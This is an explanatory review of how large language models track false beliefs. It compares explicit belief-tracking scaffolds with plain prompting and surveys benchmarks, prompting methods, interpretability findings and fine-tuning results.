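# Theory of Mind in LLM Agents: Explicit Belief Tracking Compared with End-to-End Prompting

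## What belief tracking is, and the two approaches compared

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, goals and intentions to others and to reason from them. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an onlooker sees a woman searching through her purse and supposes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and thinks it is in there. Belief tracking is the part of this ability that concerns who believes what, and how those beliefs change (or fail to change) as events unfold. A large language model (LLM) needs it when working with people. A colleague who missed this morning's change of plan will act on the old plan, and an assistant that overlooks this will offer the wrong help.

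Researchers have tried two broad approaches. In end-to-end prompting, the model receives the full story and a question and answers in free text, with or without written reasoning. In explicit belief tracking, the system keeps a separate, inspectable record of what each person has observed and believes, and answers from that record. The prompts, data structures and code that manage this process are called the scaffold, and the underlying model, whose weights are unchanged, is called the backbone.

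### The false-belief test

Predicting what someone will do often requires no theory of mind. Bloom and German (2000) describe an observer who knows there is chocolate in a basket and watches someone search for food. The observer can expect the person to look in the basket simply because the chocolate is there. A test of theory of mind therefore needs someone who holds a false belief, usually because they missed a change.

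Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published such a test in 1983. Children aged three to nine watched a character put an object in one place, then saw it moved to another while he was away, and had to point to where he would look when he returned. Across two such sketches, none of the three- to four-year-olds passed, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds, according to the paper's abstract, which is reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry. Forgetting explains few of the middle group's errors, since only about 20% of them came with a failure to remember where the object had been at first.

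In a similar story, Ana puts a key in a drawer while Ben is in the room. Ben leaves, and Ana moves the key to a box. In version A, Ben does not see the move. In version B, he watches through a window without Ana noticing.

| Question | Version A: Ben sees nothing | Version B: Ben watches unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the key? | Box | Box |
| Where does Ben think the key is? | Drawer | Box |
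| Where does Ana think Ben thinks the key is? | Drawer | Drawer |

The order of a belief question is the number of people whose beliefs are nested in it. A question about the key's location is zero-order, one about Ben's belief is first-order, and one about Ana's belief about Ben's belief is second-order. Of these two beliefs, only Ben's is wrong in version A, and only Ana's is wrong in version B.

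We can also ask what Ben thinks Ana believes. If asked in version A where Ana thinks the key is, Ben should say the drawer, because that is where they last saw it together. A third-order question (where does Ben think Ana thinks Ben thinks it is?) has no definite answer in version B unless the story specifies whether Ben knows he went unnoticed. Short stories quickly run out of such detail. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 895 stories with the characters' beliefs written out, stops at third-order beliefs because its annotators found too little reliable evidence for anything deeper.

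In version A, the first-order and second-order answers are the same, so someone who works out only Ben's belief gets both right. In version B the answers differ, but someone who wrongly answers "box" could be giving either the key's real location or Ben's actual belief. Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, removed this ambiguity by having a third character later move the object to another place, unseen by the other two. Only 17% of the answers from the 72 five- and six-year-olds they tested were correct. Of the wrong answers, 65% matched the first-order belief and 29% matched the real location, so most of these children were already reasoning about a character's belief, but at the first order instead of the second.

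Adults find the tasks easy. In *Normal Performance in Non-Visual Social Cognition Tasks in Women with Turner Syndrome*, Anaki, Zadikov-Mor and colleagues (2018) read stories built like versions A and B to 52 women, half of whom had Turner syndrome, a chromosomal condition. Accuracy over all questions, including checks on memory and on the real location, averaged 99% for the first-order stories and 96% for the second-order ones.

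People can also form false beliefs about each other's beliefs when they learn the same fact separately. *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment* describes the classic ice-cream van task, in which two people separately learn that a van has moved from the park to the church. Neither knows that the other has heard, so each should expect the other to go to the park.

### From the world to an action

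The state of the world affects what Ben does through his observations and beliefs. The key is in a box, but in version A, Ben saw it go into the drawer and saw nothing after he left. His belief changes only when he observes something, so he still believes the key is in the drawer. Because he acts on his belief and his goal, he opens the drawer if he wants the key. That action changes the world, and he now sees that the drawer is empty.

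A model that reads the whole story is outside this chain. Its input includes the sentence about the box, which is the latest statement of where the key is, and nothing in that sentence shows that it is unavailable to Ben. The model has to connect the sentence with the earlier "Ben leaves" and then disregard it when working out Ben's belief. Qian, Liu and Ji (2026), in *UserHarness*, a scaffold that follows all four links, call the failure to do so perspective leakage, meaning that the answer is based on the information the model has instead of on what the person in question could know. In version A, leakage gives "box" for Ben's belief. In version B, it happens to give the correct first-order answer, so only the second-order question reveals the mistake.

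Current models often pass compact stories like this one but have trouble in less familiar settings. The fullest recent evidence comes from role-play. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) had models speak as characters in 480 scenes whose written input contained something the character could not perceive, such as a remark out of earshot. To correct for guessing, Zhang gave each scene a twin with a different hidden fact and subtracted mentions of the twin's fact. Across 11 open-weight models, net use of the hidden content was 67 percentage points for speech in a language the character did not know and 72 points for speech the character could not hear. Yet when Zhang asked the models about the language barrier out of character, ten of the 11 answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes.

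Earlier models also showed this gap between observation and belief. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, tested eight models on two sets of stories and found them fairly good at naming who had perceived each sentence (78% and 93% accuracy on average). Even when given the correct list of perceivers, the models did worse on false beliefs than on true ones, so a model told that Ben was out of the room might still not answer "drawer".

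Zhang found that five of six proprietary models rarely leaked, staying at or below 9 points in the main conditions. Their low scores depended partly on layout. When Zhang changed the prompt, the character description, the arrangement of the scene data and the question together, leakage rose from 0 to 21 points for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.5 to 13 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, but barely changed for the other four. Role-play may cause more leakage than a direct question does, since readers of fiction routinely learn what the characters missed. Zhang's models leaked nearly the same amount whether they played the character or wrote the character's line as the scene's author.

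### The range from prompt to program

*Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts 19 methods into a prompting paradigm and a model-based one, with hybrids between them. In practice, the methods differ by degree in how much of the process of getting from observation to belief happens inside the language model rather than in code.

Plain prompting leaves all belief tracking to the model. Asking for step-by-step reasoning adds text before the answer but does not specify what that text contains.

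A perspective step requires the model to work out what Ben could know before it answers. One variant, SimToM, cuts the story down to the events Ben observed, so in version A the move to the box is removed before the model answers. *PICTURE* (2026) keeps the whole story and has the model identify which events the character does and does not know about. Cutting removes the sentence that could mislead the model, but a wrong cut also removes evidence the answer needs. Keeping the whole story avoids that loss, but the model can still be misled by that sentence.

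A free-text ledger goes further by having the model write out everyone's mental state. The scratchpad in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) is a typical example. It instructs the model to identify the agents and objects, track the variables (belief, emotion, intention, action), and resolve conflicts between the world and each agent's belief before answering. The model does all this in a single pass. For version A, a good ledger would contain a line such as "Ben: saw key put in drawer, left before move, believes drawer".

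Nothing outside the model checks that line. If the model wrongly writes "believes box", its answer repeats the mistake. Zhang tried a related prompt, in which the model first lists what the character can perceive and understand and then replies from the list. The prompt cut net use of hidden content by 65% on average, but the benefit depended on keeping that content off the list. Four models did so and then used almost none of it in their replies, whereas one put the hidden facts into 91% of its lists for speech the character could not understand. Writing out a full set of beliefs is even harder. When Bawatneh and colleagues had models extract every relevant belief from a story, the best reached 61.6% on F1, a score that penalises both missing and spurious entries, and performance dropped where models had to turn story facts into the beliefs of particular people.

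In the next group of methods, code maintains the record. Jung and colleagues' own method, PercepToM, uses code for only part of the process. The model labels who perceived each sentence, a simple string-matching program extracts the sentences Ben perceived, and the model answers from those. SymbolicToM, an earlier system, builds a graph of beliefs for each character with hand-crafted algorithms. For version B, such a program can store "Ben: box" and "Ana's picture of Ben: drawer" as separate entries, and a later sentence about the box can overwrite the second only if a rule allows it. The observation and update rules differ from system to system.

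Code works best when it has a record of who perceived what. Zhang's "character view" replaces each event the character cannot access with whatever remains observable, such as someone appearing to put something away. This reduced net use of hidden content from 61 points to zero across the open-weight models and left their use of permitted content almost unchanged. A game engine stores who can hear whom, but in a prose story a person or program has to infer this first, which reintroduces errors.

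Probabilistic inference over mental states is at the far end of the range. In this method, called inverse planning, the program keeps several hypotheses about a person's beliefs and goals and weighs them by how likely they make the person's actions. Suppose the story doesn't say whether Ben looked through the window, but he comes back for the key and walks straight to the box. We would expect this in version B, but in version A he would have to make a lucky guess, so the program gives more weight to B. The other methods mostly need the story to specify who saw what, while inverse planning can work from behaviour but needs assumptions about how people act on their beliefs.

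### Where a gain could come from

A scaffold may outscore plain prompting on such stories because its record keeps Ben's belief separate from the key's location. The gain may also come from extra computation, since scaffolds usually call the model several times, and a plain prompt given the same amount of computation might do as well. A third possible source is hand-written rules. If a programmer has written a rule that an absent person's belief doesn't change, and the test stories involve only people leaving rooms and objects being moved, then much of the apparent theory of mind comes from that rule.

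More reasoning evidently narrows the gap in some models but not in others. Switching on extended reasoning in seven of Zhang's open-weight models changed the leak from foreign speech by only 0.8 points. The leak from unheard speech fell by 8.5 points, but almost entirely because of one model. Claude Sonnet 5.5's gap fell from 26 points to 3 in one condition at a higher reasoning setting.

*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the three explanations. In its system, PDDL-MIND, a model translates the story into a formal planning language with seven kinds of action, such as moving, opening and telling. A program then executes each action whose preconditions hold, and the model answers from the resulting sequence of states. The researchers also tested two variants, one without the execution step and one in which the model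 writes the action rules itself. Each of the three versions makes three model calls. The scores below are percentages for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on the benchmarks MMToM-QA, which covers one person's beliefs and goals in a household, and MuMa-ToM, which covers several people interacting.

| Method | Model calls | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | 1 | 61.4 | 41.8 |
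| Model writes its own action rules | 3 | 74.9 | 78.9 |
| Researchers' rules, no execution | 3 | 77.4 | 79.6 |
| Researchers' rules, executed by program | 3 | 88.3 | 88.8 |

The second row adds both a structured record and two more model calls, so its gain over the first row cannot be attributed to either one alone. The last step, execution, adds no model call, so extra model computation cannot explain the final gain of 9 to 11 points. The rules may still explain it, because the researchers wrote the transitions that the program executes to fit the kinds of event that recur in these benchmarks. Yi and colleagues accept this, and treat the gain as a measure of how much of a benchmark's difficulty such rules remove. A correct record also does not guarantee a correct answer. Of 40 remaining errors that they inspected, 27 were failures of reasoning from a correct sequence of states.

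As a further control, *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which stores beliefs as a probability distribution outside the model, includes a baseline tracker that writes its beliefs in ordinary language. This tests whether any record would help or only a probabilistic one. Separating the effect of rules from that of records requires testing on stories that the rule-writers have not seen, and published systems do not always meet that condition. Qian and colleagues, for example, refined the rules for the rules-only version of UserHarness on the test stories themselves, though without using the answers.

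## Prompt-only approaches and where they fail

Prompt-only methods differ in what the model writes before it answers and in how much of the story is still in its context when it answers. Most published comparisons involve three methods: a direct question, chain-of-thought prompting (the model writes out its reasoning first), and SimToM, which splits the task into two separate calls.

### One story, three prompts

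In version A of the story about Ana and Ben, Ana moves the key from the drawer to the box after Ben has left. If we ask a model directly where Ben thinks the key is, the typical mistake is "box". The model outputs only its answer, so we can't tell whether it failed to track Ben's exit or tracked it but didn't use it to infer his belief.

A chain-of-thought prompt adds an instruction such as "Reason step by step before answering", the wording Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023) used in *Think Twice*. A good chain tracks what Ben saw. He saw the key go into the drawer and left before it was moved to the box, so he believes it is still in the drawer. But the instruction does not specify whom to track, and the model can just as easily track the key from the drawer to the box. Each step is then true, but the chain answers where the key is instead of where Ben thinks it is. Wilf and colleagues found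 that chain-of-thought answers often gave the real state of affairs in this way.

SimToM is an alternative that uses two model calls. The first gives the model the story and asks which events Ben knows about. The correct reply lists two: Ana putting the key in the drawer and Ben leaving. The second call contains only this list and the original question, so the model can no longer use the box in its answer.

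The risk is now in the filtering step. If the list wrongly includes the move, the answer will be "box" again. In Version B, where Ben watches through the window, the model can make the opposite mistake. If it drops everything after "Ben leaves", it deletes something he saw, and the answering step cannot recover it. *PICTURE* keeps the whole story in view and also uses two calls, but the second only extracts the final answer from the reasoning in the first.

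SimToM is also limited on second-order questions because it filters the story for only one person. On the ToMi benchmark, Wilf and colleagues' code takes the third word of the question as that person's name, which is Ana in "Where does Ana think Ben thinks the key is?" Filtering version B by what Ana knows removes the detail that Ben is at the window and leaves what amounts to version A, including the move to the box. The model then has to work out Ben's belief from that text without further filtering, so the same leakage can occur at this step.

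### How much the filter helps

Wilf and colleagues compared the three prompts on two benchmarks. ToMi consists of template-generated stories about moved objects, while BigToM has more natural stories, which GPT-4 wrote. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. These are the percentages correct on false-belief questions:

| Benchmark | Model | Direct question | Chain-of-thought | SimToM |
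|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | Llama 2 13B | 39.25 | 16.5 | 35.5 |
| ToMi | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.25 | 34.0 | 81.0 |
| ToMi | GPT-4 | 25.5 | 74.25 | 87.75 |
| BigToM | Llama 2 13B | 41.25 | 52.25 | 61.75 |
| BigToM | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.0 | 56.25 | 70.5 |
| BigToM | GPT-4 | 89.0 | 93.25 | 92.0 |

GPT-4's 25.5% is far below chance, which suggests that it consistently chose the object's real location. A chain-of-thought instruction corrected most of these errors, but it halved GPT-3.5's score on the same stories. *Mind the Perspective* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the wider literature, where step-by-step methods that help with mathematics have had mixed effects on theory of mind.

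Extra computation alone does not seem to explain SimToM's advantage. Wilf and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 with self-consistency, which samples several chains of thought and takes the most common answer. It scored 33.5% on ToMi's false-belief questions, about the same as a single chain. Combining both SimToM steps in one prompt also worked much less well than separating them, though the instructions were nearly the same. The advantage seems to come from removing the misleading sentence before the model answers.

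When people rather than the model filtered the stories, accuracy was nearly perfect on both benchmarks, so most of the remaining errors came from the filtering. Jung and colleagues gave their models the full story and a correct list of perceivers, but the models still had trouble with false beliefs. Together, these results suggest that removing text works better than annotating it, at least for models of that generation and for stories in which knowing about an event mostly means having been there.

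### Altered false-belief stories

By early 2023, models were passing standard false-belief stories at a level that Michal Kosinski compared to nine-year-old children. Tomer Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) challenged this by changing details that reverse the correct answer. In one standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label because they can't see inside. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. According to Keller and Eisenmann's *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5 passed many original stories but failed the altered ones, as if it had recognised the type of story and supplied the usual answer.

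Two studies from early 2026 updated this test and reached seemingly opposite conclusions. In *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) wrote seven base stories and altered each in up to ten ways. They tested six open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, once with a direct question and once with a chain-of-thought prompt that had the model record the character's belief after every sentence. The table gives average accuracy for some of the alterations.

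| Change to the story | Direct question (%) | Chain-of-thought (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 89.6 |
| Irrelevant details added | 66.7 | 78.6 |
| A known trickster gives misleading information | 36.1 | 61.1 |
| Transparent container | 38.9 | 43.5 |
| Object is on the container, not in it | 32.9 | 24.2 |
| Character cannot interpret the label | 35.4 | 27.1 |
| Object changes state by itself | 55.7 | 43.6 |
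| Belief follows from someone's feelings | 37.6 | 25.5 |

Written reasoning helped most on the trickster stories, followed by the unaltered ones and those with irrelevant details. It hurt performance on several kinds of story where an early detail, such as the character being unable to read, governed everything that followed. Nickel and colleagues suggest that such details have less influence on the answer as the number of intermediate steps grows. That does not explain the gain on the trickster stories, which also depend on something the character knows from the start.

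Their format also shows where an error enters. One story opens with an opaque bag that contains sweets. The character has not looked inside, so the correct first entry is "unknown", but a model may write "sweets", which is perspective leakage. Nickel and colleagues compared the models' chains with hand-written ones and found that chain correctness correlated with answer correctness at 0.31 to 0.58. In five of the six models, chain-of-thought helped substantially only when the chain was correct.

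De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. They wrote 14 new questions based on seven of Ullman's alterations and graded both the answer and the explanation. Anthropic's Claude got full marks on ten of the 14 with its thinking mode on, and earned seven of those ten points with it off. In one story that Claude got wrong without thinking, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it reversed its answer and pointed out that he had just put the toys in. De Haan and colleagues interpret such reversals as a sign that the model could solve the problem but did not reliably find the solution.

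The other four questions defeated nearly every model. They concern a transparent container and an object placed on something instead of in it. OpenAI's GPT-5 got half marks on the transparent container and nothing on the other change, while the remaining models scored zero on all four. In one of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while he is away. Claude identified a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. But the flower is lying in plain view when he comes back. (One could defend Claude's answer by supposing that Adu heads straight for the chest without looking around, so this item is less clear-cut than the transparent bag.)

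The two studies therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Nickel and colleagues tested systems one or two generations older and left out reasoning models because they could not control the form of those models' chains. Where the alterations overlap, both studies found that visibility was a persistent problem. Both also used few questions. The step sizes in Nickel and colleagues' percentages imply that each model was tested on about 8 to 14 questions per alteration, so one answer could shift its score by seven points or more.

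When a model fails to notice that a transparent bag reveals its contents, the error may have little to do with beliefs. Pi and colleagues (2025), cited by Keller and Eisenmann, analysed models' errors on Ullman's stories and traced many of them to gaps in knowledge about the physical world. Stating the implication outright, for instance that the person can see what is in the bag, resolved many of the errors. Filtering the story by what a character knows would not help in these cases unless the model drew that inference first.

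### FANToM and its strict score

Short stories about hidden objects also differ from most of what an assistant would have to follow. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar et al., 2023) is a benchmark built from 256 small-talk conversations in which people come and go. In one, Kailey leaves to get coffee and returns after the others have discussed Linda's new golden retriever. The model reads everything, including the part she missed. A short excerpt averages about 14 turns of 22 words each, compared with five turns of four words in ToMi.

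For each fact that someone missed, the benchmark has six types of question, all of which depend on who knows that fact.

| Subject | Formats | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Free text; choice of two answers | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? |
| Answerability | List of people; yes or no for each person | Who could say what breed the dog is? |
| Information access | List of people; yes or no for each person | Who knows that it is a golden retriever? |

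In the two-answer format, the wrong option repeats words from the conversation ("golden retriever"), while the right one is that Kailey does not know the breed, so a model that matches words will pick the wrong one. For the lists, one missing or extra name makes the whole answer wrong.

The "All" score counts a set as passed only if the model correctly answers every question in it other than the free-text one. It is meant to detect what Kim and colleagues call illusory theory of mind, where a model gets one question format right but fails another that needs the same reasoning. For example, a model that answers that Kailey doesn't know the breed but then lists her among those who do is not consistently tracking who knows what.

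In 2023, the best model score on this measure was GPT-4's 12.3, compared with 87.5 for people. Chain-of-thought prompting improved most models' scores but didn't substantially close the gap. De Haan and colleagues reprint later scores of 11.1 for GPT-4o and 44.4 for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In a 2026 rerun, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60.

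The rerun used a stratified sample of 174 of the benchmark's 870 question sets, and a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, graded the answers instead of the original string-matching and text-similarity rules. These changes make the comparison with 2023 inexact, though they are unlikely to account for a rise of 55 points. The human figure is less reliable because it comes from graduate students who worked through only 32 sets. A score of 87.5 means they got 28 right, and three more mistakes would have lowered it by nine points. Kim and colleagues also did not ask the students the yes-or-no questions, which they considered redundant after the lists, so a student could fail a set in only three ways, compared with at least five for a model.

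People scored about equally well on every format. The 2026 models did better when choosing between two stated beliefs than when listing who knew something. They made two main kinds of error. Sometimes they ignored who had been present. In one conversation, Josue describes volunteering in a village in Ecuador before Nathaniel arrives, but Claude Opus 4.8 treated Nathaniel as knowing about it. At other times, they wrongly left people off a list because the conversation didn't spell out what those people knew. GPT-5.5 left out Cash, who had heard another participant respond to the remark in question.

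These errors are opposites, so a general instruction to be stricter about access would reduce one and probably increase the other. SimToM also does not apply directly to the lists, because they do not specify a single person to filter for. It would need a separate pass for each participant.

A model's answer can differ from the answer key without being wrong. In one conversation, Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is present. Elena leaves, Nina comes in and announces that she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know the tradition, because she was absent when he described it. The model answered that Collin believes she does know it, because he seems to mistake her for Elena. A commenter objected that the benchmark was tracking who had access to the information, while the model was tracking whom Collin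 thought he was talking to. The person who ran the test agreed that these were competing explanations and proposed grading the model's reasoning as well as its answer.

The objection is sound for this conversation, and it matters more for a strict score than for ordinary accuracy because one faulty answer key can fail an entire set. Kim and colleagues had already discarded about 8.6% of the question sets after human checkers flagged errors. The number of questionable items that remain is unknown, so some of the 20-point gap between GPT-5.5 and the students may be due to errors in the benchmark.

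### Recalling a belief that has changed

FANToM tests what people know once the conversation is over. An assistant may also need to know what someone believed earlier, for example to explain their actions. Suppose that in version A, Ben comes back and Ana tells him the key is in the box. He now believes it is there, but he used to believe it was in the drawer. A filter for what Ben knows keeps both locations, since he has learned of both, but doesn't separate the old belief from the new one.

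In *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026) had language models play out two-person conversations in which one speaker changes their mind at a planned point. In one, Alex assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings, then learns that it requires 24 hours' notice. Four-option multiple-choice questions ask what Alex believed before the change, what he believes after it, and when it happened.

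Across six models, accuracy averaged 63.9% for the new belief and 67.5% for the time of the change, but only 27.7% for the old belief, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, reached 40.9%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 12.1%, so far below chance that it must have systematically chosen a wrong option, most likely the updated belief. Questions about false beliefs, at 44.7%, were much easier than questions about past beliefs.

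Nguyen and colleagues compare this to recency effects in human memory, where new information interferes with recalling what it replaced. The way the conversations were constructed may contribute, because phrases such as "I just realized" draw attention to the new belief and nothing comparable marks the old one. Language models also generated and checked the questions, and without a human score it is unclear how many are answerable. The models tested included GPT-4o mini and open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, but no reasoning models, so the result may not apply to current systems.

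### What built-in reasoning has fixed

Most current models now handle the simplest stories. When De Haan and colleagues tested models on standard first-order and second-order stories about moved objects, only Grok-3-mini, a small model from xAI, made a mistake. Claude succeeded even with thinking switched off, so these stories no longer require extended reasoning. In its reasoning summaries for harder stories, Claude sometimes set out what each character knew before answering, without being prompted to. This resembles SimToM's filtering step, except that the full story remains in the model's context.

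But high scores on false-belief questions can hide a bias toward attributing ignorance. De Haan and colleagues reprint results for a reworded version of ToMi that also includes true-belief questions, where the character does know the object's location. At low reasoning effort, OpenAI's o3-mini answered 62.5% of the false-belief questions and 65.5% of the true-belief questions correctly. At high effort, it answered 99.5% and 28.5% correctly. The average stayed at 64%, so the extra reasoning had only made the model more likely to attribute ignorance. In version B, such a model would answer that Ben still believes the key is in the drawer, even though he watched Ana move it. The larger o1 had the same bias, but more effort reduced it slightly. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 49% on true-belief questions and stayed near 97% on false-belief questions.

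Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* that long reasoning can hurt performance. They compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same families on three benchmarks. The strongest evidence came from HiToM, whose questions go up to fourth order. OpenAI's o3 dropped from 83.8% accuracy at its lowest effort setting to 69.3% at its highest, and DeepSeek-R1's errors clustered in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Removing the multiple-choice options raised R1's accuracy from 54.9% to 69.1%. Gong and colleagues conclude that the models searched for reasons to pick an option instead of deducing the answer.

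A simpler possible explanation is that many of the long, wrong responses ran out of space before reaching an answer. The researchers limited output to 2,048 tokens, roughly 8,000 characters of English, wherever the setting was adjustable. This would also explain why Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, improved from 48.1% to 70.6% when they interrupted its reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer. Removing the options could help in the same way if it shortened the reasoning.

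The limit is less likely to explain their results on ToMATO, a benchmark of role-played conversations where long responses were less of a problem. Non-reasoning models scored higher in every comparison there, by between half a point (GPT-4o over o3) and about six points (the two modes of Qwen3-8B). On ToMBench, which covers a wider range of mental states, the reasoning models scored higher in every model family.

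## What a model tracks internally, and training in place of a scaffold

The best argument against keeping a record of beliefs outside the model is that the model may already keep one inside. If a model answers "drawer" without writing anything first, it may have tracked Ben's belief in its activations, the numbers it computes between reading the story and producing a word. A written record would then duplicate that tracking, and training might improve the tracking more than extra prompts and code would.

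### Reading and editing activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector of numbers that every layer updates. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the model produces its answer from the last token's vector.

In probing, researchers train a simple classifier on these vectors to predict something about the story, such as where Ben believes the key is. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues used this method to read different characters' beliefs from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

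Causal intervention tests whether it does. Researchers run the model on two stories that differ in one respect, copy part of the activations from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes as predicted. Suppose Ben leaves in one story and stays in the other. If copying a single vector changes the answer from "box" to "drawer", the answer depends on something in that vector.

### How a model retrieves a belief

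Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used interventions to trace the whole process, mainly in Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. If we ask what Bob believes the bottle contains, the model takes four steps to reach "beer":

1. It labels each character, object and drink by order of appearance. Bob is the first character and the bottle is the first object. These labels sit on the character and object tokens in layers 20 to 34.
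2. It copies the labels for Bob and the bottle to the token "beer", which has its own label, "first drink". In layers 33 to 38, this token's vector binds the three labels together.
3. The question mentions Bob and the bottle, so their labels also reach the final token. Attention heads match them with the same pair of labels on "beer" and retrieve "first drink".
4. The final token carries this label until about layer 52. Over the next few layers, attention heads use it to find the word "beer".

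Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. The model stores one copy of the label beside the information and another where it will need that information, then retrieves the information by matching the two copies.

The best evidence for the last two steps comes from copying the final token's vector from one story into another. In one story, the correct answer is "coffee", the second drink mentioned. In the other, which has different drinks in the reverse order, it is "tea", the first drink mentioned. When the researchers copied the vector from the tea story into the coffee story after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is the first drink in the coffee story but the wrong answer for both stories. At that depth, the vector must have held the drink's position, not its name.

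A sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions" adds another lookback. The model gives the sentence a label, which later tokens use to retrieve information about Carla, probably her order label. The model can then include what Carla did in Bob's beliefs.

This is close to what a ledger stores, and Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in two other models. But of 15 models, only those three scored above 80% both with and without the sentences about who could see whom, and the interventions used only stories that the model answered correctly. The prompt also included the rule that beliefs come only from acting or observing. No character in these stories holds a false belief, since each either knows what a container holds or doesn't. Preliminary tests on BigToM, which does include false beliefs, found similar lookbacks. None of the three models reliably handled who could see whom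 in stories with three characters.

### Outdated beliefs, photographs and variables

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, studied false beliefs directly. They mainly used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one of the models in which Prakash and colleagues had found lookbacks, and repeated part of the analysis in Google's Gemma-2-27B-it.

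In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and its owner later drives it to Juniper Lane. She either watches the move or has already left. A matching story replaces Alice with a photograph taken before or after the move. A third task uses Python code, where `b = a.copy()` keeps the old values when the list `a` changes, while `b = a` does not. All three tasks require judging whether something still matches the current state, but only the first involves a mind.

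Sahin and colleagues swapped the output of one attention head at a time between paired prompts. Some pairs differed in whether the belief was out of date but had the same answer, and others differed only in the answer. The heads that mattered for the first kind of pair were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and those for the second were in layers 36 to 46. The earlier heads detect that a representation no longer matches the world, and the later heads retrieve the answer. When both changed at once, each head's effect was close to the sum of its two separate effects (a correlation of 0.98). Gemma showed the same pattern.

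The divergence heads were largely the same in all three tasks. The pattern of effects across heads for beliefs correlated at 0.90 with the pattern for code and at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs. The researchers also measured how the outputs of 22 of these heads differed between outdated and current photographs, then added that difference while the model processed belief stories. This moved the model towards the opposite answer by 23.2 logits, the units in which a model scores possible next words. A difference taken from the belief stories themselves moved it by 20.9, and one taken from code by 15.6. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, as the difference from belief stories had 68% as much effect on photograph questions as the photographs' own difference, and 36% as much effect on code questions as code's own.

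Reversing the signal just before layer 42 also redirected the later heads' attention between the old and new locations, but it seldom changed the final answer. Adding the signal to true-belief stories made the model choose the outdated location in 31.1% of cases, and removing it from false-belief stories made it choose the current location in only 5.3%. Some of the answer-fetching heads come before layer 42, so they may already have fetched the answer before the signal was reversed.

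These results imply that a model can pass a false-belief test without any ability specific to minds. People may differ, since brain-imaging studies have found a region that responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs. But general machinery can still track beliefs. If the model answers "Elm Avenue" because Alice's information is out of date, it answers for the right reason, even if the same heads also handle Python lists. The results also don't rule out belief-specific circuits elsewhere in the model, because Sahin and colleagues used only three story templates and first-order questions. In version B, Ana's view of what Ben believes is out of date while Ben's own belief is correct, so the model would have to attach the divergence signal to the right person, which nobody has shown these heads can do.

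A mechanism that works in simple stories can also fail in harder ones. ExploreToM generates stories by searching for sequences of events that a chosen model gets wrong. Sahin and colleagues cite accuracies of 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B on such stories.

### Training on theory-of-mind questions

Training could make internal tracking more reliable without a scaffold. In supervised fine-tuning, researchers adjust the model's weights so that it reproduces correct answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its reasoning and an answer, and a program rewards it if the answer is correct. The program usually checks the format too, but nothing checks whether the reasoning makes sense.

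*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The training set had 2,000 questions in the style of HiToM, up to third order, and 1,200 from ExploreToM. The table gives accuracy (%) on fourth-order questions and on ToMi, neither of which was in the training set.

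| Model | Fourth-order: untrained | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning | ToMi: untrained | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8 | 85.8 | 88.2 | 29.4 | 54.3 | 77.8 |
| 3B | 27.5 | 88.2 | 92.7 | 47.8 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| 7B | 28.8 | 82.8 | 94.0 | 54.7 | 74.0 | 80.9 |
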